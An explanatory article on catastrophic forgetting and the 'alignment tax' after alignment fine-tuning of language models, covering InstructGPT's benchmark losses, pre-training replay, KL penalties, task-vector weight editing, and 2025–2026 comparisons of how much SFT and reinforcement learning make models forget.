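# Catastrophic forgetting after alignment fine-tuning of language models, and layer scaling as a remedy

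## Forgetting, alignment tuning and weight editing: the basic concepts

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when training a neural network on a new task makes it lose performance on earlier ones. Language models show a form of it after alignment tuning, which trains a model to fit human preferences after its general training. A model that has become more helpful to its users may translate worse or answer fewer reading-comprehension questions correctly. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax.

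Developers can try to reduce forgetting by changing the training itself, for instance by mixing old data in with the new. Or they can train as usual and then edit the weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. Editing takes little compute because it needs no further training, only the weights from before and after tuning and a way to test the result. The simplest edit, model averaging, blends the two sets of weights in a single ratio. Layer scaling is a finer version that keeps more of the change from tuning in some layers of the network than in others.

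### The stages of training

Developers train a language model in stages, each starting from the weights produced by the previous one. The first stage, pre-training, trains the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) argued in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, that predicting web pages well does not make a model a good assistant. The later stages are meant to make it one. Roitman's textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still covers much the same sequence, with an added "mid-training" step that prepares a model for reinforcement learning.

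Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to give higher probability to example answers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors to label data and write good example answers. The SFT set had about 13,000 prompts, a tiny amount of text compared with a pre-training corpus.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) optimises a score that stands in for human approval. People compare several answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer the higher number. Training then pushes the language model towards answers that score well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the quantity to maximise, averaged over prompts and answers, as

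r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y an answer, r the reward model's score, π the model in training and π_ref a fixed reference model, normally the one that came out of SFT. KL divergence measures how far one model's output probabilities lie from another's: it is the average, over answers drawn from π, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers and the tuned model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37; if the two models agree exactly, it is zero. The constant β sets the price of drifting.

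Researchers have tried using the KL term as a safeguard against forgetting, but Rafailov and colleagues describe it as a way to keep the model in the region where the reward model is accurate and to stop it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The term is also averaged only over the prompts in the tuning data. If those contain no French, it does not directly penalize changes in how the model translates French.

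Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimises the same trade-off without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: for any reward r, the best model under the formula above is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled so that the total is one. Turned round, this expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities, plus a rescaling term that depends on the prompt alone. That term is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels when one subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is a loss that needs only a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l:

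−log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger for pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL constraint still enters implicitly, through the reference model in the denominators.

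Some developers also personalise a model, tuning it to the preferences of one user or a small group. In a sense, all alignment tuning already favours a particular group's preferences. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers. Personalisation narrows the group further and usually leaves less data, since one person supplies far fewer comparisons than a team of paid contractors.

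### Why new training disturbs old behaviour

The idea of catastrophic forgetting is older than language models. McCloskey and Cohen (1989), in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, described how learning new patterns can suddenly and completely erase what a network had learned before. A review by French (1999), *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, describes their best-known experiment, in which they trained a small network on 17 sums that involve adding one until it got all of them right, and then on 17 sums that involve adding two. Within five learning trials on the new sums, accuracy on the old ones had dropped from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial it was 0%.

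People forget more gradually than this. French compares the result with an older experiment by Barnes and Underwood, whose subjects learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal") and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. The new pairs interfered with the old ones, but gradually. The word "catastrophic" distinguishes the networks' forgetting from this gradual kind, and *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) still applies it to modern deep networks.

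Networks forget because they use the same weights for every task. Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the current examples. If some of those weights also matter for translation, translation changes as a side effect, and a training objective with no term for translation does nothing to correct the damage. This matters less in pre-training, where the tasks are mixed together and later translation examples correct what other examples disturbed. Alignment tuning may include no translation examples, in which case the damage remains.

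French describes the same idea geometrically. A trained network sits at a point in the space of all possible weights where it answers well. Training on new data moves it to a point that suits that data, and forgetting is catastrophic when the new point is useless for the old data. The experiments suggested that the space contains cliffs, where even a small step wrecks earlier learning. If performance varied smoothly, a short move would do little harm.

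The 1989 network had only a few dozen sums to learn, so it is a poor model of GPT-3, and French's review gives a reason to expect milder losses in language models. McRae and Hetherington found that in highly structured domains, a network first trained on a random sample of the domain no longer forgot catastrophically when it learned more of it, because the new examples resembled the old ones closely enough not to interfere. Language is highly structured and pre-training covers a very large sample of it, which may partly explain why tuned language models tend to lose some points on a benchmark rather than everything, as the addition network did.

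### The alignment tax and the starting checkpoint

The term "alignment tax" reflects the worry that "aligned models may be weaker than raw or unaligned models", as Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) put it in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. In one test, they used only a prompt for alignment. They took models already fine-tuned on Python code, put a long prompt of 14 example conversations before the task and measured how well the models wrote code. The smaller models did worse with the prompt, while the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters (another word for weights), did better. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so the alignment tax on the smaller models involved no forgetting. Later writers mostly use the term more narrowly, for the loss of other capabilities that comes with alignment tuning. In this sense, the tax is a case of catastrophic forgetting.

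A drop in a test score can therefore mean either that the knowledge is gone from the weights or that it is still there but the test's prompt no longer brings it out. On Lambada, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, Askell and colleagues found that formatting details changed the score much more than their alignment prompt did. Researchers had already met the same ambiguity in much smaller networks. Hetherington and Seidenberg, whose work French reviews, found that a network could often relearn very quickly material that it seemed to have lost entirely. Later work showed that some forgetting is deeper than this.

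Forgetting is also always relative to a starting checkpoint, the saved weights from which a stage of tuning began. For example, a model might score 60 on a reading test after pre-training, 66 after SFT and 62 after RLHF. RLHF lowered the score by four points from the SFT checkpoint, but alignment tuning as a whole raised it by two points from the pre-trained checkpoint. A paper that reports only one of these changes can make the same model look damaged or improved.

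Two of the main studies of language models use different baselines. Ouyang and colleagues reported losses on several public benchmarks by comparing InstructGPT with the original GPT-3, so their figures include the effects of both SFT and RLHF. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared the model after RLHF with the same model after instruction tuning, a form of SFT, which isolates the effect of RLHF. The sizes of the tax in the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

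### Task vectors and what one can do with them

Once there is a starting checkpoint, one can subtract it. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call the result a task vector:

τ = θ_tuned − θ_start

where θ is the full list of a model's weights. They subtract the pre-trained weights. For a study of RLHF or DPO alone, the natural choice is the checkpoint where that stage began. One can then add the vector back in any proportion λ, to get a new model with weights θ_start + λτ. With λ = 1 this is the tuned model and with λ = 0 the starting one. A "model" with three weights shows what happens in between.

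| | Start | Tuned | τ | Start + 0.5τ | Layer factors 0, 0.5, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Weight 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | −0.2 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Weight 3 | −1.0 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.7 | −0.4 |

Adding half of τ puts every weight halfway between its old and tuned values. This is the same as averaging the two models, since θ_start + λτ equals (1 − λ)θ_start + λθ_tuned. The last column treats each weight as a separate layer and applies a different share of the change to each. The first weight keeps its old value, the last keeps its tuned value, and the middle one ends up between its old and tuned values.

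It makes sense to treat layers differently because they seem to have different functions. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, from shallow ones near the input to deep ones near the output. Lin and colleagues argue that the shallow layers hold features that many tasks share, such as good representations of words. If so, changing them could disturb many tasks at once. LiNeS, a 2024 method tested mostly on image models, applies this idea by multiplying each layer's fine-tuning changes by a factor that rises linearly from the first layer to the last.

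This arithmetic doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A model whose weights are halfway between those of two others may not be halfway between them in ability, and it could be worse than both if the cliffs that French describes lie between them. This has to be tested by experiment, and the early results were encouraging. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a small language model by present standards, on toxic comments and then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better) rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size changed neither number. The effect therefore depended on the vector's direction, and subtracting the vector left general ability nearly intact.

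That experiment used toxicity as the target task and prediction of Wikipedia text as a control task, to check what else had changed. Comparing target and control tasks also reveals forgetting. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models, which match images with text, on eight image-recognition tasks in turn. For the smallest model, average accuracy on the target tasks rose from 48.3% to 90.2%, while accuracy on ImageNet, the control, fell from 63.4% to 48.2%. The largest model they tried lost only about three points on ImageNet.

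Many developers never compute a full task vector, because they train with low-rank adaptation. *LoRA* (2021) introduced this method, which freezes the existing weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the sizes that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives as typical, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of almost 17 million. The model runs on the sum of the frozen weights and the addition, so its behaviour on old tasks can still change, like that of any other tuned model. Each addition is the task vector for its matrix, restricted to low rank. Crisostomi (2026) argues in *Model Merging* that task vectors from ordinary fine-tuning also have a low-rank structure, so this restriction may matter less than one would expect.

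Each of these methods has a setting, such as λ, the rank or β, that controls how much the model forgets. Changing it to reduce forgetting usually also reduces the alignment gained from tuning, so comparing methods at a single setting reveals little about which is better. Researchers instead test a range of settings and plot reward against performance on old tasks. They then compare the methods' Pareto fronts, the sets of trade-offs at which neither score can improve without lowering the other. One method is better than another if it keeps more of the old performance at every level of reward. If the two curves cross, the better method depends on how much forgetting the developer will accept.

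## InstructGPT: benchmark losses after RLHF and the use of pre-training data to reduce them

When Ouyang and colleagues compared the largest versions of InstructGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's labellers preferred InstructGPT's answer 85% of the time. But RLHF also lowered the scores on several public benchmarks. The researchers worried that such losses give people a reason to use unaligned models, so they looked for a way of training that would avoid them.

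Ouyang et al. (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 at three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they optimised the reward with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, and called the results "PPO" models. They trained a second set of models, "PPO-ptx", on pre-training text as well during this stage. "InstructGPT" normally refers to the PPO-ptx models.

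### Which scores fell

The table shows the largest model's scores in the few-shot setting, where the prompt contains some solved examples before the question.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage, some unanswerable) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (passage questions that often need arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC (a series of questions about one passage) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
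| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the right continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (whether a passage supports a conclusion) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

The first three rows use F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer. Translation uses BLEU, a similar measure for translated text, and the last two rows are accuracies in percent.

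PPO lowered the model's SQuADv2 score by almost 18 points and its translation score by a third. But its RTE score rose by about ten points, though that test has only 277 questions, and its accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative stayed at 94.4%.

On the three reading tests, most or all of the loss appears only after PPO. The difference between the SFT and PPO columns only approximates the effect of RLHF, because reinforcement learning started from a separate SFT run that was shorter and included 10% pre-training data.

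The largest model also lost the most. On SQuADv2, the 1.3B model lost 10.8 points, the 6B model 10.0 and the 175B model 17.8. The 6B model also lost the least and the 175B model the most on DROP, QuAC, translation and HellaSwag. Three unevenly spaced sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the results give no sign that scale alone removes these losses.

Some of the losses depend heavily on the prompt. In the zero-shot setting, where the prompt contains no solved examples, SFT alone lowered the 175B model's DROP score from 27.5 to 15.8. With four example passages in the prompt, the same SFT model scored slightly higher than GPT-3. It could evidently still do the task, and without examples it may have answered in a form that the scoring did not reward, such as a full sentence where the reference was "25 to 44". The PPO model's few-shot losses are harder to explain this way, because its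 score was still low even though the examples showed the expected form.

### The training objective

The PPO-ptx models maximise the following quantity, written here in the notation used above for RLHF:

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

The first average is over customer prompts x and the answers y that the model being trained generates for them. The second is over passages z from GPT-3's pre-training data. Setting γ to zero gives the plain PPO objective.

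The reward r pulls the model towards answers that labellers would prefer. One reward model with 6 billion parameters scored the answers for all three model sizes. The difference between two answers' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that a labeller prefers the first to the second.

The second term is the KL penalty, which keeps the model's answers to customer prompts close to those of the SFT model. OpenAI used β = 0.02, which still allows the answers to change a good deal. If training makes an answer 1,000 times as probable as it was under the SFT model, the penalty is 0.02 × ln 1,000, or about 0.14. The answer's reward offsets this penalty if the reward model predicts that labellers would prefer the answer to the alternative about 53% of the time.

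The last term, with coefficient γ = 27.8, is the ordinary pre-training objective. It raises the probability of real text from the original corpus, which helps preserve the model's predictions on everything the sampled text covers, including tasks that customers rarely ask for. Each update adds a gradient computed from the customer prompts to one computed from the pre-training text. If the reward gradient would change a weight in a way that makes the model worse at predicting French, the pre-training gradient counteracts that change.

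Mixing pre-training data into RLHF recovered most of the lost points. As the table shows, the 175B PPO-ptx model matched GPT-3 on few-shot SQuADv2 and beat it on HellaSwag, but remained two to three points behind on DROP and translation. The zero-shot gaps were larger. The model trailed GPT-3 by more than four points on both SQuADv2 and translation, and scored 15.2 on DROP against GPT-3's 27.5.

### Why a larger KL penalty was not enough

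Raising β is a simpler remedy because it needs no extra data, but it did not fully restore the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP at any value tested. Ouyang and colleagues tried it on the 1.3B model, with γ set to zero and GPT-3 itself as the reference model. They raised β in steps up to 2.0, 100 times the default, and the reward dropped sharply at high values. On the same model, a γ of 20 or more restored both scores. Raising γ also lowered the reward, but they found a value at which the scores recovered with only a small loss of reward.

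A penalty towards the SFT model could at best preserve that model's abilities, so any damage already done by SFT could explain this result. That explanation doesn't apply when GPT-3 is the reference, and the researchers report similar results with both references.

The more likely reason is that the penalty covers only the prompts used in tuning. The benchmarks are not much like OpenAI's customer prompts. Labellers classed 45.6% of the prompts as open-ended generation and 2.6% as closed question answering, the category nearest to SQuADv2 and DROP. More than 96% of the data was in English, so damage to the model's French adds almost nothing to the penalty, however large β is.

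The direction of the divergence may also matter. The KL penalty averages over answers that the tuned model writes, so it only lightly penalizes the model for no longer writing certain answers. Suppose that the reference model gives terse answers 10% of the time and the tuned model never does, with the probabilities of all other answers scaled up in proportion. The divergence is ln(1/0.9), about 0.11, and the penalty at β = 0.02 is 0.002. The pre-training term instead penalizes the model for giving a fixed passage a low probability, and this penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

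Lin and colleagues tried KL penalties from 0.05 to 0.2 on a model with 3 billion parameters and likewise found that a larger penalty only partly reduced the forgetting.

### What the remedy costs

Training on old data alongside new data is called experience replay. OpenAI used eight pre-training examples for every answer that the model wrote during reinforcement learning, or about two million examples in all, which doubled the training time. With a ratio of four, the model often became worse at predicting pre-training text as training went on. A ratio of 32 gave better human ratings in preliminary tests but made training several times longer. With the ratio of eight, training the 175B PPO-ptx model took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, under 2% of the 3,640 that pre-training had taken.

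Replay also reversed some of RLHF's gains on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With the standard question-and-answer prompt, the share of the 175B model's answers that were both true and informative rose from 25% to 75% with PPO, but only to 69% with PPO-ptx. The difference was much larger for the 1.3B model, where PPO raised the share from 19% to 52% and PPO-ptx only to 29%. Labellers' overall preferences barely changed when OpenAI added the pre-training text, so the lower TruthfulQA scores would not have been apparent from human ratings alone.

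Replaying pre-training data did not stop the decline entirely. In a training run twice as long, the 1.3B PPO-ptx model's scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and fell slightly below them.

Replay is harder for most other developers because it needs the pre-training data, which, as Lin and colleagues point out, the companies that release models often keep private. Even developers with access can replay only a tiny sample. When Lin and colleagues tested replay on a model with an open corpus, the replayed text covered about 0.03% of the 1.2 trillion tokens of pre-training data. They suggest that such a small sample may underrepresent some of the abilities one wants to keep. In the same test, averaging the weights did better than replay on two of three groups of benchmarks.

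### Model size and the tax

A month after the InstructGPT paper, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) reported a more favourable result in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They applied RLHF to models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, without replaying pre-training data. The small models' benchmark scores fell, a loss the researchers call a "severe" alignment tax. The 13B and 52B models scored higher after RLHF on zero-shot tests and about the same on few-shot tests. These large models improved on every benchmark except TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge.

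The same pattern appeared in programming when Bai and colleagues took models already fine-tuned on Python code and ran RLHF on ordinary conversations that contained very little code. Small models became worse at writing code, while large ones improved, presumably because they had become better at following instructions in general. The researchers warn that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones, and they cite earlier work in which larger models were much less prone to catastrophic forgetting.

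The human feedback came from conversations with 52B models, which meant that small models had to learn from text much less like their own than large models did. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have helped the large models, so the comparison does not cleanly isolate the effect of size.

Anthropic's result for large models is also hard to reconcile with InstructGPT, whose largest version lost the most. Anthropic's tests were largely multiple-choice, while OpenAI's worst losses came on tasks where the model has to write an answer that matches a reference. This difference cannot be the whole explanation, because both teams used HellaSwag, on which OpenAI's 175B model fell from 78.1% to 74.3% in the zero-shot setting while Anthropic's large models improved. OpenAI's SFT model had already dropped to 75.3%, and Anthropic skipped SFT, using a method closer to prompting instead. SFT could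 therefore account for much of the difference on HellaSwag, though neither team ran the experiment that would settle it.

Measurements from 2025 onwards suggest that the size of the alignment tax depends on both the training method and how losses are counted. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a severe tax after ordinary SFT and a smaller one after a modified version. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) counts newly wrong and newly right answers separately, since the two can cancel out in an average.

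### Calibration

Alignment tuning can also harm a model's calibration, which accuracy scores do not measure. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it assigns a probability of 80% are correct. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training but less so after alignment tuning.

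A model can lose calibration without losing accuracy. Suppose it picks the right option 70% of the time and gives its choice an average probability of 70%. If tuning raises the average probability to 95% without changing its choices, its benchmark score stays the same, but its confidence will mislead users who rely on it.

The RLHF objective gives a reason to expect this. The derivation of DPO shows that the best model under the KL-penalised objective multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β). With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148, which turns an even split between two answers into more than 99% for one of them. Actual training stops well short of this optimum, but Bai and colleagues observed that reinforcement learning tends to make a model's outputs much narrower. Pre-training, in contrast, rewards a model for matching how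 often each continuation actually occurs.

Later results are mixed. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when their answers were grouped by meaning, and that post-training can break this calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-trained Qwen3 models were better calibrated than their base versions across model sizes and under all three uncertainty-estimation methods it used. Alignment tuning can therefore cause the calibration loss that OpenAI saw in GPT-4, but it does not always do so.

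## Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning: which forgets more and why

InstructGPT's worst losses appeared after reinforcement learning (RL), but OpenAI was not trying to compare RL with SFT. The two stages used different data, and RL followed SFT. In autumn 2025, two research groups compared the methods directly by using each to teach the same starting checkpoint the same task, then measuring changes in its other abilities. Both found that SFT caused far more forgetting. They attributed this to RL training the model on its own answers, which keeps it closer to its original behaviour. Later experiments only partly support this, and they suggest that SFT with gentler settings causes much less forgetting than the two groups reported.

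In both studies, the reward depended only on whether an answer was correct. RLHF uses a reward model fitted to human judgements, so applying the results to alignment tuning is an inference.

### The comparisons of 2025

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open model, separately on maths problems, chemistry questions and tool use, which requires writing correct calls to software. For RL, they used GRPO (group relative policy optimization) without a KL penalty. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. For SFT on maths and chemistry, they used example answers written by stronger models, keeping only those that reached the correct result.

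The experiments compared the methods at equal performance on the new task by training dozens of models with different settings and plotting the Pareto fronts. Six benchmarks, including HellaSwag, TruthfulQA and a coding test, measured how much of their earlier ability the models had lost. With RL, these scores stayed almost flat as the new skill improved. With SFT they fell, most steeply in maths, where even a small gain came with a sharp loss. On chemistry and tool use, models trained with SFT kept some of their old abilities at moderate accuracy, then lost them quickly as accuracy rose further. Larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, started from higher scores in SFT on chemistry but showed the same trade-off.

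*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) tested four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The new tasks were IFEval (obeying explicit instructions about an answer's form), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and Countdown (combining given numbers into an equation that reaches a target). Llama 3.3 70B wrote the answers used for SFT. The table shows the results for the two larger models in percentage points. "Loss" is the average drop on tasks the model did not train on, including a maths benchmark and two safety tests. A negative loss is an improvement.

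| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

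The fairest comparison is Qwen on MMLU, where SFT and GRPO gained about the same, but SFT lost 14.6 points elsewhere while GRPO lost 0.2. On IFEval, SFT both gained more and forgot more, so the larger gain may explain some of the extra forgetting.

In some of these losses, the model probably still has the ability but fails to use it. On AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary chat, the Llama model won 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 before training, 42.0% after RL on Countdown and 0.0% after SFT on Countdown. After SFT, the model had probably started to answer every prompt as if it were a puzzle. Two passes over arithmetic puzzles seem unlikely to have erased everything it knew about conversation.

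### How reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model

In RL, a policy is a model that chooses answers, and training is "on-policy" if it uses answers from the current model. GRPO is on-policy because it samples new answers from the updated model each round. An answer that the model practically never writes is practically never rewarded, so RL mostly shifts probability among answers that the model already gives.

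SFT trains the model on answers that it did not generate. The loss for each example is −log π(y|x), which is largest for the answers to which the model assigns the lowest probability, and it has no term that penalizes moving away from the starting model. SFT therefore pulls the model towards the style of the example answers, even if the model rarely uses that style.

This matters because most questions have more than one acceptable answer. Suppose a question has two right answers, A and B, such as a short solution and a long one. The starting model gives A 40% of the time, B 10% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. In the ideal case, RL multiplies the probability of both right answers by the same factor. The SFT dataset happens to contain only B.

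| | Start | After RL | After SFT on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 40% | 79.2% | 1% |
| B (right) | 10% | 19.8% | 98% |
| Wrong answers | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| KL divergence from start | 0 | 1.61 | 3.20 |

Both tuned models are right 99% of the time, but SFT has moved the model twice as far. The divergence here is KL(π₀ ‖ π), where π₀ is the starting model, so the average runs over answers that the starting model would give. For the RL column it is

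0.4 ln(0.40/0.792) + 0.1 ln(0.10/0.198) + 0.5 ln(0.50/0.01) ≈ 1.61

The SFT model's figure is higher mainly because it has almost stopped giving answer A, which used to be the most common right answer. If the dataset had contained A and B in a ratio of four to one, SFT could have produced the same result as RL.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this. Removing the wrong answers from a model's distribution of answers to a question leaves the distribution closest to the original, in KL divergence, among all those that are always right. An RL step with a right-or-wrong reward moves the model towards this filtered distribution. Under certain conditions, repeating the step leads to the nearest policy that is always right. They call this bias towards nearby solutions "RL's razor". Neural networks do not meet the conditions exactly, so the theorem explains a general tendency but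 does not guarantee the outcome of a particular run.

How much SFT changes a model also depends on where the training examples come from. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that after SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B, a Gemma model forgot across a much broader range of tasks than Qwen3-14B did. Qwen3-14B's own answers are more similar to those of Qwen3-32B, but the two fine-tuned models differ in other ways too, so this evidence is only suggestive.

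The result surprised Chen and colleagues, because a standard argument implies the opposite. One can describe both methods as bringing the model closer to an ideal policy, but they minimise the KL divergence in opposite directions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the directions differ in which distribution supplies the samples, which is the target for SFT and the model itself for RL. The SFT direction heavily penalises a model for missing any part of the target, so one might expect SFT to preserve more of what the model could do.

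They looked for the flaw in this argument with a simulation that represented the model's knowledge as bell curves. The argument held when a single curve had to move from the old task to the new one. For the same gain on the new task, the SFT-like objective lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old task and the RL-like one lost 0.70. They then gave the model two curves, one over the old task and a spare one nearer to the new task. The RL-like objective moved the spare curve and left the other almost unchanged, while the SFT-like objective also drew probability away from the old task and lost 0.12 of the overlap. A language model has many kinds of behaviour, so it probably resembles the second case more.

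In the same simulation, RL also began to forget when the new task lay far from both curves. This may partly explain why InstructGPT lost so much under RLHF, although nobody has tested that directly.

### Divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that the KL divergence between the starting and tuned models, averaged over prompts from the new task, predicts forgetting under both methods. Researchers can measure this divergence during training without data from the old tasks.

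They tested this most thoroughly on a small image network, because they could train it hundreds of times. They first trained it to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. In the digit task, any even label counted as correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd digit, so many different solutions were equally accurate. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. When they plotted forgetting against the KL divergence, runs with RL and with two different sets of SFT labels all fell on one curve. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). For the language models R² was 0.71, and the researchers attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates.

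Other measures predicted forgetting less well on the digit task. The same divergence taken in the opposite direction came close, at 0.93, but measures of how far the weights had moved reached only 0.34 to 0.58. A small task vector therefore does not necessarily mean little forgetting, which matters for methods that edit weights after training. Shenfeld and colleagues also checked an earlier claim that RL forgets less because it changes only a small share of the weights. They traced the small share to a 16-bit number format that rounds very small updates to zero. With 32-bit numbers, RL changed weights throughout the network, and the models performed the same.

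### Does a small divergence prevent forgetting?

Divergence can predict forgetting well without causing it. SFT and RL runs differ in many other ways, and one of those differences could cause both.

Shenfeld and colleagues addressed this by changing the data used for SFT. For each digit image, they considered the label distributions that always give a correct label and calculated the one closest to the starting network's own. SFT on labels drawn from these distributions caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on labels from an RL-trained network also matched that network on both tasks. These results show that SFT can retain as much as RL if it uses suitable labels.

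RL differs from SFT in that it trains on the model's own answers and makes wrong answers less likely. Another test on the chemistry questions compared methods with each combination of these two features. A simple form of RL that learned only from the model's own right answers forgot about as little as GRPO. SimPO, a preference method that made wrong answers from another model less likely, forgot about as much as SFT. RL's reduced forgetting therefore came from training on the model's own answers.

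None of this evidence fully separates the effect of divergence from other possible causes. Labels close to what a network already outputs may also be easier to learn, and so disturb the network less in general. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain the mechanism by which a larger divergence on a new task would damage performance on old ones.

Chen and colleagues found a looser relationship between divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 across their two smallest models (an R² of only about 0.27 for a linear fit). GRPO had both the smallest divergence and the smallest losses, as the theory predicts, but among the different kinds of SFT, smaller divergence often didn't mean less forgetting. For example, after training on MMLU with answers from the 70B model, the 1B Llama model had a divergence of 48.4 and lost 28.9 points on other tasks. After training on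 its own answers, it had a smaller divergence of 39.3 but lost 34.6 points.

The second of these runs also counts against the idea that training on filtered answers keeps a model close to its starting point. The model wrote five answers to each question, and the researchers trained it on the correct ones. In theory this should lead to the nearest policy that is always correct, but the divergence was almost ten times as large as under GRPO. This is probably because two passes over a few fixed answers teach the model those particular texts rather than the broader distribution they came from. When Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each pass, it forgot little or nothing and learned as much as with ordinary SFT. They also removed the KL penalty from GRPO, which made almost no difference except for the Llama models on IFEval, so RL apparently stays close to its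 starting point mostly for other reasons.

Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Control for Homeostatic Optimization*, limited the divergence more directly by adding a KL penalty to SFT. For Llama 3.2 3B, the penalty cut the average drop on MMLU from 6.3 points to 0.8, but it also lowered scores on the new tasks by 0.5 to 5 points. For the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, it cut the MMLU drop only from 6.3 points to 5.1. These were single runs, but they suggest that limiting the divergence can reduce forgetting and that the size of the benefit varies a good deal.

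Keeping a model's outputs close to the original's may work better for preventing forgetting than for undoing it. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) reports that pulling outputs back towards the original's after SFT restored only part of the lost ability. It also reports broad losses after self-distillation, a form of on-policy training in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the example answer. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a case in which the RL model retained more than the SFT model despite diverging further from the original.

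The most serious challenge to the comparisons is that their results may depend on the training settings. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated the experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B had lost 38.5 points after SFT on MMLU. With a lower learning rate (smaller training steps) and fewer examples per step, SFT matched GRPO's gain on MMLU with essentially no loss elsewhere. In a tool-use experiment with Qwen 2.5 7B, a gentler setting scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on the old ones. A developer who picks the run with the best new-task score will miss such settings.

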